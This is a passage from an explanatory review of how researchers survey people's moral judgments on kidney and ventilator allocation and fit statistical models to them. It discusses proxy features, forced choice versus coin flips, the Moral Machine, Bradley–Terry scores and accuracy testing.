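In the kidney survey, respondents mentioned age 80 times and expected length and quality of life 8 times. Yet people may care about a patient's age mainly because younger patients usually have longer to live. If so, the researchers dropped the feature people cared about and kept a proxy for it.

There is good evidence that people consider age largely because they associate it with medical benefit. When Chan and colleagues asked why age mattered, 64 per cent of the explanations were medical, such as life expectancy, chance of recovery and quality of life. Only 7 per cent explicitly appealed to something non-medical, such as past contributions to society. In the second survey, a longer life expectancy got an average rating of 1.30, much further from zero than age. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public* describes a similar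 pattern for donor organs, with 51.3 per cent of respondents choosing prognosis or maximum benefit as the most important criterion and 24 per cent choosing age as the least important. Many people seem to lose interest in age once they can choose medical benefit directly.

But some people have a separate reason to favour the young. The "fair innings" argument is that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, so people who have not yet had it should come first. *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* reviews earlier surveys in which the public thought that younger people should have a chance to live and also expected them to do better after a transplant. Suppose that patients aged 30 and 60 would each gain ten years from a kidney. Someone who cares only about years gained has no reason to prefer either, while someone who believes in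 fair innings will choose the younger. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose experiments of this kind, which vary life expectancy independently of age and health.

Without such experiments, a model may go wrong whenever the younger patient doesn't have the better prospects. If the nurse sees only that one patient is 30 and the other 70, she will probably assume that the younger one has more years to gain, and the model will attribute her whole preference to age. It will then rank a 30-year-old with a failing heart above a fit 70-year-old who would live longer with the kidney. The British Medical Association (BMA), the UK doctors' professional body, gave a similar reason for excluding age from its guidance on ventilators, noting that a younger patient with other illnesses can have a worse chance of survival than an older one.

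The practical argument for keeping age is that a hospital knows a patient's age exactly but can only estimate life expectancy. The safest course is to put both on the list and include some cases in which the younger patient does not have the longer life expectancy. This requires more questions, but it lets researchers tell whether people care about age itself.

Other stand-ins bring back features that people have rejected. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of post codes, which correlate with race and wealth. Post codes are easy to exclude because few people would think them important in their own right. Time on the waiting list is harder to exclude because almost everyone in the Duke survey accepted it, but a patient with better doctors may be diagnosed earlier and so join the list sooner. Counting from the time the kidneys failed would remove part of that advantage, though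 not the advantages of wealth in general.

Even a medical test result can carry information about behaviour. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues point out that the UK's score for allocating livers includes whether a patient has hepatitis C. The infection affects how well the liver will do, but it is also associated with injecting drugs and drinking, so using it may mean selecting against people who are likely to do either. They suggest that developers could exclude a predictor that correlates strongly with ethnic group, with some loss of accuracy, and monitor the outcomes for different groups. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on why the feature was included. Hepatitis C is used to improve a forecast, so another predictor could replace it, but a better forecast couldn't replace waiting time, which is included because people think that those who have waited longer deserve their turn.

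### How much agreement is enough

The public sometimes wants to count a feature that hospitals reject. In the ventilator surveys, people broadly agreed with the BMA that medical benefit should count and that race and gender should not. But 57 per cent also favoured patients with dependants, whom the BMA guidance did not prioritise. The BMA, in turn, would have given priority to all hospital staff as essential workers, whereas fewer than half of the public favoured staff who did not treat COVID-19 patients. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, likewise found that the UK public endorsed factors in the existing guidance and others outside it.

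Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the public's view some authority because the public pays for public hospitals, and because people may be less willing to support a hospital that ignores their values. They add that experts sometimes learn from the public. Experts might learn, as Chan and colleagues suggest, that caring for children and elderly relatives could also count as essential work if priority for essential workers is meant to limit social disruption. These reasons don't show that a hospital should adopt whatever a majority wants, and the moral question of whether a patient's value to others may count at all can't be settled by survey percentages. But researchers can include dependants in a survey to learn how much weight people give them, and a hospital that objects to counting them can still run the finished model as if all patients had the same number of dependants.

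Researchers must also decide how large a majority makes a feature relevant. Chan and colleagues counted any rating other than 0 as a vote for relevance and tested whether the share of such votes differed from one half by more than chance could easily explain. They set a strict standard because they were testing 30 features. With 505 people, a feature counted as relevant if its share was about 57 per cent or more, and as irrelevant if it was about 43 per cent or less. They called anything in between divisive. Disability narrowly missed the upper cutoff, with about 57 per cent of people giving it some weight, so they classed it as divisive.

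This rule is flawed because the share it requires depends on the size of the survey. With 5,000 people, a little over 52 per cent would be enough, so a larger survey could move a feature from divisive to relevant without anybody changing their mind. A better rule would set the required share in advance, say at two-thirds, and use the statistics only to judge whether the wider public reaches it.

People can also agree that a feature matters but disagree about whether it should count for or against a patient. A low chance of survival is the best example, since 79 per cent gave it weight, but 51 per cent counted it against the patient and 28 per cent in the patient's favour. Some may have thought the ventilator would be wasted on such a patient, and others may have wanted to help whoever was worst off. A model of one person can learn which way that person counts the feature, but an average over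 everybody would partly cancel the two views and make the feature look less important than most people think it is.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the model is for. More than three-quarters of the ventilator respondents gave no weight to whether a patient belonged to a minority race, but those who did counted it, on average, in the patient's favour. A psychologist who wants to predict how those people would choose needs to include race, while a hospital has good reason to leave it out, even though doing so overrules them.

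## Building conflicts that show how people weigh the features

A list of relevant features doesn't show how much each one counts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would rather work out the weights from the choices people make when shown conflicts than ask for the weights directly. They think people are better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight those features should have in a conflict.

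Evidence from outside morality partly supports this view. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people reported with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies (1 would be a perfect match), and people knew their own weights better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found an average correlation of only 0.40 between parents' ratings of importance and the weights inferred from their choices. Parents' stated weights would have led to a different school in 18 per cent of 2,674 choices. People clearly know something about their own weights, but an error in nearly one choice in five is a high rate for decisions about kidneys.

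Another drawback of asking directly is that "How important is age?" has no clear answer until people know whether the patients are two years apart or forty. A conflict includes that information.

The nurse's three invented answers show how choices reveal weights. Her weights can be compared by how many years of youth make up for one daily drink. She chose the 30-year-old who had five drinks a day over the 70-year-old abstainer, so one daily drink is worth less than 8 years to her. She chose a 60-year-old abstainer over a 50-year-old who had five drinks a day, so it is worth more than 2 years. In her third answer, she chose a 60-year-old abstainer over a 40-year-old who had three drinks a day, which raises the lower limit to 6⅔ years.

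A good fourth question would set three drinks against 22 years, or 7⅓ years per drink. This is the middle of the remaining range, so either answer would rule out half of it. A choice between a 30-year-old non-drinker and a 70-year-old drinker would reveal nothing about the rate, because both features favour the same patient.

An interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), built a conflict of this kind for each participant. The interviewers asked which features were relevant, picked two, and presented two patients who differed only in those features, with one feature favouring each patient. This isolates the trade-off between two features, but it can't show whether a third would change that trade-off.

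### Far more pairs than anyone can answer

Freedman and colleagues gave each of their three features two values. A patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Combining these values gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 imaginary patients, called profiles. Eight profiles form 28 pairs, and all 289 participants judged every pair, which produced 8,092 choices.

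If people prefer the younger patient, the lighter drinker and the one who hasn't had cancer, only 9 of these 28 pairs were conflicts, in which people must trade one feature against another. The other 19 can confirm that people have these preferences, but one patient in each is at least as good on every feature.

With *n* features of *k* values each, there are *kⁿ* profiles and *kⁿ*(*kⁿ* − 1)/2 pairs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used four features with three values each: decades of life gained, child dependants, drinks per day and past serious crimes. That makes 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs. Participants answered 60 questions per session, so covering every pair would have taken each person 54 sessions. For a second study with five features, they counted 5,760,000 possible comparisons, which includes each pair of patients in both orders.

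If the features simply add up, four features have only four weights to estimate, so nobody needs to answer every possible question. But features might interact. Dependants might count for more when the patient is young, for example. Researchers would then also have to consider the six possible pairs of features, and perhaps larger combinations. They can therefore ask fewer questions only by assuming something about how people combine the features.

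The easiest way to choose a subset is at random, as Boerstler and colleagues did for 52 of the 60 questions in each session of their first study. Random selection requires no assumption about how people decide, so researchers can later use the same answers to test many kinds of model. But it wastes questions on pairs that contain no conflict, which make up 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs (37.5 per cent) if everyone agrees which value of each feature is better.

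Conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods common in market research, offers fixed designs that spread the questions evenly. For Freedman's features, four of the eight profiles could be enough:

- young, light drinker, no cancer
- young, heavy drinker, cancer
- old, light drinker, cancer
- old, heavy drinker, no cancer

For any two of the three features (age, drinking and cancer), every combination appears once. Pairing the last three profiles also gives three conflicts, each between only two features. But some explanations become impossible to separate, because the patients who have had cancer are exactly the young heavy drinkers and the old light drinkers. If people are especially hard on young heavy drinkers, the analysis will attribute part of that to cancer.

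### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

The nurse's fourth question depended on her first three answers. Choosing questions this way is called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of it on simulated people. The version-space method fits a model to the answers so far and chooses the pair whose scores are closest to a tie. The Bayesian method tracks how plausible different sets of weights are. For each possible question, it takes the uncertainty about the answer, subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, and chooses the question with the largest difference. This avoids questions on which the person would waver whatever their weights, since the answers would reveal little about those weights.

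Each simulated person had a random weight for every feature and chose whichever option had the higher total. The researchers asked between 5 and 50 questions, tested the fitted model on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 simulated people. Both methods always beat random questions when people's weights were steady, their answers had no noise and the model was of the right kind.

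The researchers then had some of the simulated people change their weights partway through the survey. In one test with five features, people began to use only their most important feature after ten questions, and the Bayesian method overtook random questions within ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

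Other simulated people followed if–then rules, such as a cut-off at age 50, while the researchers fitted a model that added up weights. In these cases, active learning helped little or not at all, and with few features it sometimes did worse than random questions. Its advantage also shrank as people used more features that were missing from the survey, but it remained when there were a few interactions between features.

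The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method kept its lead when people had steady weights but sometimes made mistakes, mostly on close calls. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither method did much better than asking random questions.

Suppose the nurse's third answer was a mistake, and a daily drink is really worth five years to her. A method that treated every answer as correct would keep testing rates between 6⅔ and 8 and never return to 5. Random questions would eventually include a conflict that exposed the mistake.

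Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies, such as giving recent answers more weight or allowing for interactions from the start, but for most of these, researchers must know in advance what is likely to go wrong. They also warn that questions chosen to suit one kind of model may work badly for another. All these results come from simulations, so they don't show how often these problems occur with real people. Still, the results support using random questions, perhaps with the obvious non-conflicts removed, for a first survey in a new area. Active learning makes more sense later, when researchers know what kind of model fits and a surgeon has time for only 30 questions.

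### Layout and wording

The layout of a question can affect the answer. Freedman and colleagues put the questions in random order and placed one patient above the other on the screen. The patient with the lower profile number was always on top for half of the participants and always underneath for the other half. Averaging over the whole group cancels out a habit of choosing the top patient, but a model of one person would still be distorted by it. The young patients had the lower numbers, so participants in the first group always saw a young patient above an old one, and a habit of choosing the top patient would have looked like a preference for youth.

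Boerstler and colleagues, who modelled individuals, shuffled the order of the features for every question. They repeated some conflicts to check whether people answered consistently, and swapped the patients' sides in the repeats. In each session, they used two questions to test attention by describing a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. If a participant gave that patient the kidney, the researchers discarded the whole session.

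More features make patients more realistic, but they may also overload the people choosing between them. Boerstler and colleagues found no convincing evidence that people answered less consistently when the patients differed in more features. But each study repeated only six conflicts, and the patients always differed in three to five features.

The question's wording matters because people don't always do what they think they should. A surgeon could truthfully say that he would give the kidney to a patient he likes, even though he thinks someone else should get it. Boerstler and colleagues asked who should get the kidney because they wanted moral judgments rather than predictions of behaviour.

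Even asking what "should" happen doesn't guarantee an impartial answer. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to judge accidents involving self-driving cars from the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The answers depended strongly on the role, and people tended to protect themselves even when more people would clearly die as a result. Respondents might therefore weigh the features differently if a survey asks them to imagine being one of the two patients rather than the doctor.

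### What a forced choice can hide

Many of these surveys make people pick one of two options. The largest example is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. Visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

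Nine factors varied across the dilemmas. Six described the possible victims: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one that was completely random. The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* counts 1,421,927 possible match-ups of victims across the six factors. The three situational factors multiply this by 18, which gives about 26 million dilemmas. With so many possibilities, the only practical choice was to select dilemmas at random, and the researchers needed a huge number of visitors to study all nine factors at once.

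People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people, women and pedestrians. Their weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course. The younger group's chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than the older group's. Because exactly one group survived in each case, people spared the younger group about three-quarters of the time.

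These figures depend on the design of the dilemmas as well as on the visitors' preferences. Age dilemmas always set younger people against older ones. The researchers estimate that if half of those dilemmas had set two groups of similar age against each other, the effect of age would have halved, even if visitors cared about age just as much. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* shows that differences in how people decide also affect how important an attribute seems in the average. An average effect of 0.49 could come from nearly everyone giving some weight to youth or from half of the visitors always sparing the young. The visitors also chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

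Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, raised the more basic objection that people who think a car should ignore sex or age had no way to say so. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, giving one group a forced choice and the other a third option, to treat both kinds of people equally. In the forced-choice group, 87.7 per cent would save women over men. In the group with the third option, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80 per cent chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

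The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording made equality attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. A small majority (53.1 per cent) preferred to spare people who were crossing the road legally.

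The reply also reported new data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 decisions, used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. They could choose equality by putting a slider in the middle. Most still favoured the young, but they favoured equality on status, contrary to their earlier choices. The sliders started at positions estimated from those choices, which may have influenced where people left them. The researchers partly addressed this by analysing the sliders that people had moved separately, and found similar results.

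The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Neither found that people, when asked directly, want cars to consider social status, and support for considering sex was weak at most. They disagree about age, but their samples and questions differ too much to settle it. A forced choice can show which factors sway people when they have to pick, but not whether they want those factors to count in a real policy. Anyone who plans to build the weights into software needs to ask about that separately.

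### What people mean by flipping a coin

When two patients need the same kidney, a lottery can treat them equally. The Duke group added a coin flip as an option in its kidney survey. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg assumed that people would choose it when they saw no significant difference between the patients, and hoped it would therefore show which differences people consider significant.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this assumption. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. 62 people could choose to flip a coin instead, while another 60 had to pick a patient. For each question, the researchers identified the patient who got more votes.

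| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

Respondents who had to choose a patient picked the more popular one 83 per cent of the time. Among those who could flip a coin instead, the figure was 89 per cent leaving out the flips and 77 per cent counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83 per cent were statistically significant. The 83 per cent figure is about what one would expect if people who wanted to flip the coin chose the more popular patient 70 per cent of the time when they had to pick. Many of them apparently leaned towards one patient but did not want that to decide who got the kidney.

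Forcing people to choose can change which option wins. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, a forced vote gives X 10 votes and Y 6. When voters can abstain, X gets 4, Y gets 5 and 7 are undecided. If the undecided votes are split equally, Y wins. A forced choice can also exaggerate a trivial difference. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to pick, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was allowed. A model trained on the forced answers would learn that a difference of one drink a week nearly always decides who gets a kidney.

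McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into mathematical models. Each patient has a utility, *u*, which is a weighted sum of age, drinking and number of dependants. Each possible response gets a score, *S*, and the probability of a response is its share of the exponentiated scores:

P(response) = *e*^S(response) / (*e*^S(A) + *e*^S(B) + *e*^S(coin))

In the simplest model, people flip the coin when the patients are too similar. The score for choosing A is *u*(A) − *u*(B), the score for choosing B is *u*(B) − *u*(A), and the score for the coin is a fixed threshold, λ. Suppose λ is 1. If A's utility is half a point higher than B's, the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the person flips the coin about 55 per cent of the time. If A's utility is two points higher, this falls to about 27 per cent.

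To compare the models, the researchers showed 40 random pairs of patients to 132 people who could flip a coin and 132 who could not. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. They left out 26 people who never used the coin. The table shows the number of people whose answers each model predicted best.

| Model: people are undecided when… | Coin flip allowed (106 people) | Forced to choose (132 people) |
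|---|---|---|
| the patients are too similar | 29 | 26 |
| the patients are very different | 11 | 31 |
| both patients have low utility | 8 | 1 |
| both patients have high utility | 22 | 1 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit model | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | 1 | 6 |
| Small neural network | 30 | 61 |

The model in which people flip the coin when the patients are too similar was the best for about a quarter of those who used the coin, while the model in which both patients have a strong claim was the best for a fifth. If similarity were the only reason people flipped, the first model should have been the best for far more of them. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single explanation fits everyone. The neural network was the best for many people but fitted others so badly that its predictions for the typical person who could flip a coin were slightly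 worse than random guessing.

The evidence for any particular explanation is weaker than the counts suggest. For the typical person in the coin group, the "high utility" model gave the actual answers an average probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the "too similar" model, 41 per cent for the standard model and 33 per cent for random guessing. With only 20 answers to learn from, chance could easily determine which of the closely matched models fit a given person best. In the forced group, the model in which people hesitate because the patients are very different did as well as the one in which they hesitate because the patients are too similar. That is psychologically hard to believe, and because nobody in that group could flip a coin, the data don't directly show when people were undecided.

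People may also flip a coin for reasons that none of these models covers. Some may think a lottery is the fairest way to choose between two people who both need a kidney, which is a moral judgment about the case that a program should try to predict. Others may not want to be responsible for the decision, and their coin flips reveal little about how they compare the patients. A survey could separate these reasons by asking people why they flipped the coin and which patient they would choose if they had to. The coin would also be a useful test of programs that stand in for people, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models rarely choose it, however researchers word the option.

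## Fitting a model and testing it on judgments it has not seen

The nurse's points give every patient a total, and the patient with the higher total is always chosen. Real answers are less regular. In the kidney survey reported in Freedman's thesis, 14 of the 289 respondents gave the kidney to a 70-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer rather than to a healthy 30-year-old who hardly drank. Some may have misread the question and others may have had unusual views, but a rule that allows no exceptions will be wrong about all of them. Researchers therefore usually fit models that predict the probability of each answer.

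### From points to probabilities

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a positive score, *p*. The chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is *i*'s share of the two scores:

P(*i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

This works like a raffle. If one patient holds three tickets and the other holds one, the first wins 75 per cent of the time. Thirty tickets against ten would give the same chance. Because only the ratio matters, researchers can set one patient's score to 1 and measure the others against it.

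To bring in the features, let *s* be a patient's total number of points and set *p* = *e*^s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*^s(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The odds of choosing A are P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is simply the difference in points:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for one feature, such as age, and β₁ is the weight of that feature. This is a logistic model. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. A feature adds nothing to the sum when both patients have the same value for it.

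Suppose that each of the nurse's points adds 0.1 to the log-odds. With five points for each daily drink, the patients she chose in her first two cases each led by 15 points, so the model gives each of those choices a probability of 82 per cent. In the third case, the younger patient led by only 5 points, so the model gives him a 62 per cent chance of being chosen and the older patient 38 per cent. The nurse's choice of the older patient is therefore mildly surprising, but it does not refute the model.

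Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make people's answers most probable. The nurse's three answers have a joint probability of 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.38, or about 0.25. If a daily drink subtracts seven points instead of five, the joint probability becomes 0.62 × 0.92 × 0.52, or about 0.30, so seven fits slightly better.

With so few answers, the fitted weights can also grow without limit. Seven points per drink reproduces all three of the nurse's choices, so each doubling of all the weights makes those choices more probable. Researchers prevent this by penalising large weights or by using information from other people's answers.

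### Why the scores don't match the answers exactly

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, 100 people compare three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, in pairs. Sixty-three choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. With *a*'s score set to 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent for the same three choices, each about one percentage point from the actual figure.

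The fit is inexact because there are three percentages to match and only two scores to adjust. In the model, the odds of *a* over *c* equal the odds of *a* over *b* (63/37, or 1.70) times the odds of *b* over *c* (58/42, or 1.38). The product is 2.35, which is a 70 per cent chance, but 72 people chose *a*. The fitted scores spread this mismatch over all three pairs.

With 100 people, chance could easily produce a gap of two points. A large gap would be a reason to doubt the model. For instance, if most people preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, no set of scores could reproduce their choices.

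### Scores for the eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues fitted two models to the real survey data. One gave each of the eight patients a separate score, and the other calculated the scores from weights for age, drinking and cancer. The table shows both, along with a correction to the feature-based scores.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Separate score | Feature-based score, as printed | Feature-based score, corrected |
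|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
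| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The printed feature-based column is in the wrong order. Adding points multiplies scores, so a patient with two unfavourable values should score the product of the scores for each value alone. Heavy drinking alone scores 0.291 and cancer alone scores 0.132, so a young heavy drinker with cancer should score 0.038. But the column lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for the 70-year-old with no other problem.

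The printed scores fall steadily in order of the patients' identification numbers, from 1 to 8. The table lists the patients by popularity instead, so somebody probably attached a sorted list of scores to the wrong labels. Putting the scores in descending order down the table makes every product correct. The corrected scores then rank the patients in the same order as the separate scores.

The survey answers support the correction. According to Freedman's thesis, respondents made 4,624 choices between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old and picked the younger patient 3,879 times. The corrected scores predict 3,878, while the printed scores predict about 4,190. The journal version repeats the misordered column from the conference version. The mistake did not affect the kidney exchange simulations, which used the separate scores.

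On the corrected scores, being 70 instead of 30 divides a patient's odds by about 11, heavy drinking by about 8, and cancer in remission by about 3. If each extra year of age and each extra daily drink reduces the odds by a constant factor, one daily drink lowers them about as much as seven years of age. The survey can't test this assumption because it used only two values per feature, so it included no patients who were 50 or had two drinks a day.

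The model also wrongly favours a 70-year-old with no other problem over a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer. It gives the older patient a 70 per cent chance of being chosen, and the separate scores give 66 per cent, but only 138 of the 289 respondents (48 per cent) chose that patient. Some people may have looked at age first and considered the rest only when the patients were the same age. A rule that picks the younger patient, then the lighter drinker, then the one without cancer agrees with the majority on all 28 pairs.

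The scores reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, so a trivial advantage that everybody agreed on would produce an enormous ratio between two patients' scores. Freedman and colleagues therefore warn against reading a score of 0.236 as meaning that a patient's life is worth about a quarter of another's. Like the Moral Machine averages, the scores also don't show whether individuals waver or firmly disagree with one another.

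### Holding answers back

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any set of answers, including those people gave because they misread the question or clicked the wrong option. To test whether the model has learned anything more general, researchers fit it to some of the answers and measure the share of the remaining answers it predicts correctly, which is called its held-out accuracy.

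Freedman and colleagues did not test their scores on unseen judgments. They fitted the scores to all 8,092 choices and then used them in simulated kidney exchanges. The simulations show who would get a kidney under those scores, but not whether the scores predict anyone's judgment. Freedman came closest to such a test in a thesis, by fitting separate scores to the half of the respondents who saw the patients in one order and the half who saw them in reverse. Both halves gave the same ranking, and no score differed by more than 0.016. Another group of online workers would therefore probably rank these eight patients similarly.

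Which answers to hold back for testing depends on what the model is for. A surgeon who wants to know what she would decide when rested needs a model that predicts her answers to new questions, so the test should hold back some of each person's answers. A hospital that wants to predict the views of people it has not surveyed should hold back all the answers from some respondents. If the model will be used on new kinds of patients, the test should hold back the answers to every question about certain kinds of patients.

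Splitting the answers at random can mix these up. In the kidney survey, each of the 28 pairs has 289 answers, so a random split would almost certainly put every pair in both parts. A program could then score well by storing which patient most people chose in each pair, but it couldn't make a prediction for a 50-year-old. The feature-based model could, but only by assuming that the effect of age is the same from 30 to 50 as from 50 to 70.

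Researchers must also choose between one model for everyone and a separate model for each person. A shared model has far more answers to learn from, but when people disagree, its prediction will be wrong for some of them. Giving the most popular answer to every question in the kidney survey would match 86.1 per cent of the responses, so no model that makes the same prediction for everyone could do better on that data.

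A personal model can beat that limit, but one person provides few answers for training and testing it. If it correctly predicts eight of a person's ten held-out answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Averaging over many people gives a much better estimate of the method's overall accuracy, but not of its accuracy for this surgeon. People's inconsistency also limits how accurate a model can be. Boerstler and colleagues found that participants gave their usual answer to contested kidney questions only 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

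### How easy questions inflate accuracy

Suppose a test has 80 easy conflicts, on which nearly everyone agrees, and 20 contested ones. A model that gets 98 per cent of the easy conflicts and 60 per cent of the contested ones right has an overall accuracy of about 90 per cent. If it tossed a coin for every contested conflict, it would still reach about 88 per cent. Overall accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts contested judgments. With 20 easy conflicts and 80 contested ones, the original model would score only about 68 per cent.

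The kidney survey has the same problem in a more extreme form, because 19 of its 28 pairs contain no conflict. According to the counts in Freedman's thesis, the most popular answer matches 93.6 per cent of the responses to those 19 pairs but only 70.2 per cent of the responses to the nine conflicts. A program that favoured youth, light drinking and good health, and chose at random whenever these conflicted, would be right about 80 per cent of the time. The fitted scores are right 85.9 per cent of the time, and the simple rule that puts age first reaches 86.1 per cent. These figures come from the answers that the researchers used for fitting, so they are not held-out accuracies, but they show that 86 per cent would mean little on a survey like this one.

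A model's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of simpler methods. Random guessing is the weakest comparison. A better one is predicting the most popular answer among other people, which shows whether a personal model has learned anything specific to that person. Another is a rule that uses only one or two features. Researchers should also report accuracy on contested questions separately, and decide which questions count as contested before they see the model's results.

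Accuracy also doesn't account for a model's confidence. If people choose a patient, a model that gave that patient a 51 per cent chance of being chosen scores the same as one that gave 99 per cent. This matters for a hospital committee that uses predictions to decide which cases to discuss, because a disagreement with a 51 per cent prediction is hardly worth discussing.

### Learning about one person from eight answers

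*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) aimed to predict the judgments of individual visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The model described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved were young, were doctors or were crossing illegally. It gave each visitor a weight for every feature and added up the weighted features of each outcome. The logistic formula then turned the difference between the two totals into a probability that the visitor would choose to swerve.

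Eight answers cannot determine 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model. They assumed that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The model estimates the group's average weights, how much people differ, and which weights are correlated. For example, someone who gives high priority to infants probably also gives it to pregnant women, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

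Suppose that nurses on average treat a daily drink as worth 4 years of youth, with a variance of 1, and that the nurse's own answers point to 7 years, with a variance of 2 because she has given so few. The model weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so its estimate for her is (4/1 + 7/2) / (1/1 + 1/2), or 5 years. As she answers more questions, the variance of her own figure falls and the model gives less weight to the average for nurses. If her answers still point to 7 and the variance falls to 0.25, the estimate rises to 6.4 years.

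For the test, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 visitors and drew samples of between 4 and 128 of them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one weight for each of the site's 20 characters and other factors, the same for everybody
- one weight for each of the 18 features, the same for everybody
- separate weights for each person, learned without reference to anybody else

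As the samples grew, the hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily, and it outperformed all three of the other models. The model with unconnected personal weights did not improve, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Predictions therefore benefited both from giving people individual weights instead of shared ones and from pooling their answers to estimate those weights.

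Among 1,727 visitors from the United States, response times were longer for dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50 per cent. The model had not used response times, so it had apparently identified choices that people found difficult.

The model's weak point is its assumption that moral weights follow a bell curve, with most people near the group average and few far from it. Sivill (2019) questions this assumption in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*. If half of the nurses ignored drinking and half thought it decisive, no nurse would hold the average view, but the model would still pull its estimate for each nurse towards it. The estimates would be worst for people with unusual views who answered only a few questions. Sivill also doubts that people took the game-like Moral Machine seriously, and applied a version of the model to a German driving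 simulator study that 201 people completed. It predicted 82 per cent of the choices, though some were presumably easy because the groups in the simulator varied in size.

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested the assumption on simulated people. They drew some people's weights from a bell curve and others' from increasingly lopsided distributions, then compared the hierarchical model with a neural network trained on as many as 2,000 people. The network did better when the weights did not follow a bell curve. But adjusting it to a person's own eight answers brought no significant improvement, so it was predicting the group's choices rather than that person's. This doesn't contradict the result from real visitors, because a network has far more numbers to adjust than a model with 18 weights and a strong starting guess, and eight answers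 improve its predictions very little.

### Using a neural network to find what is missing

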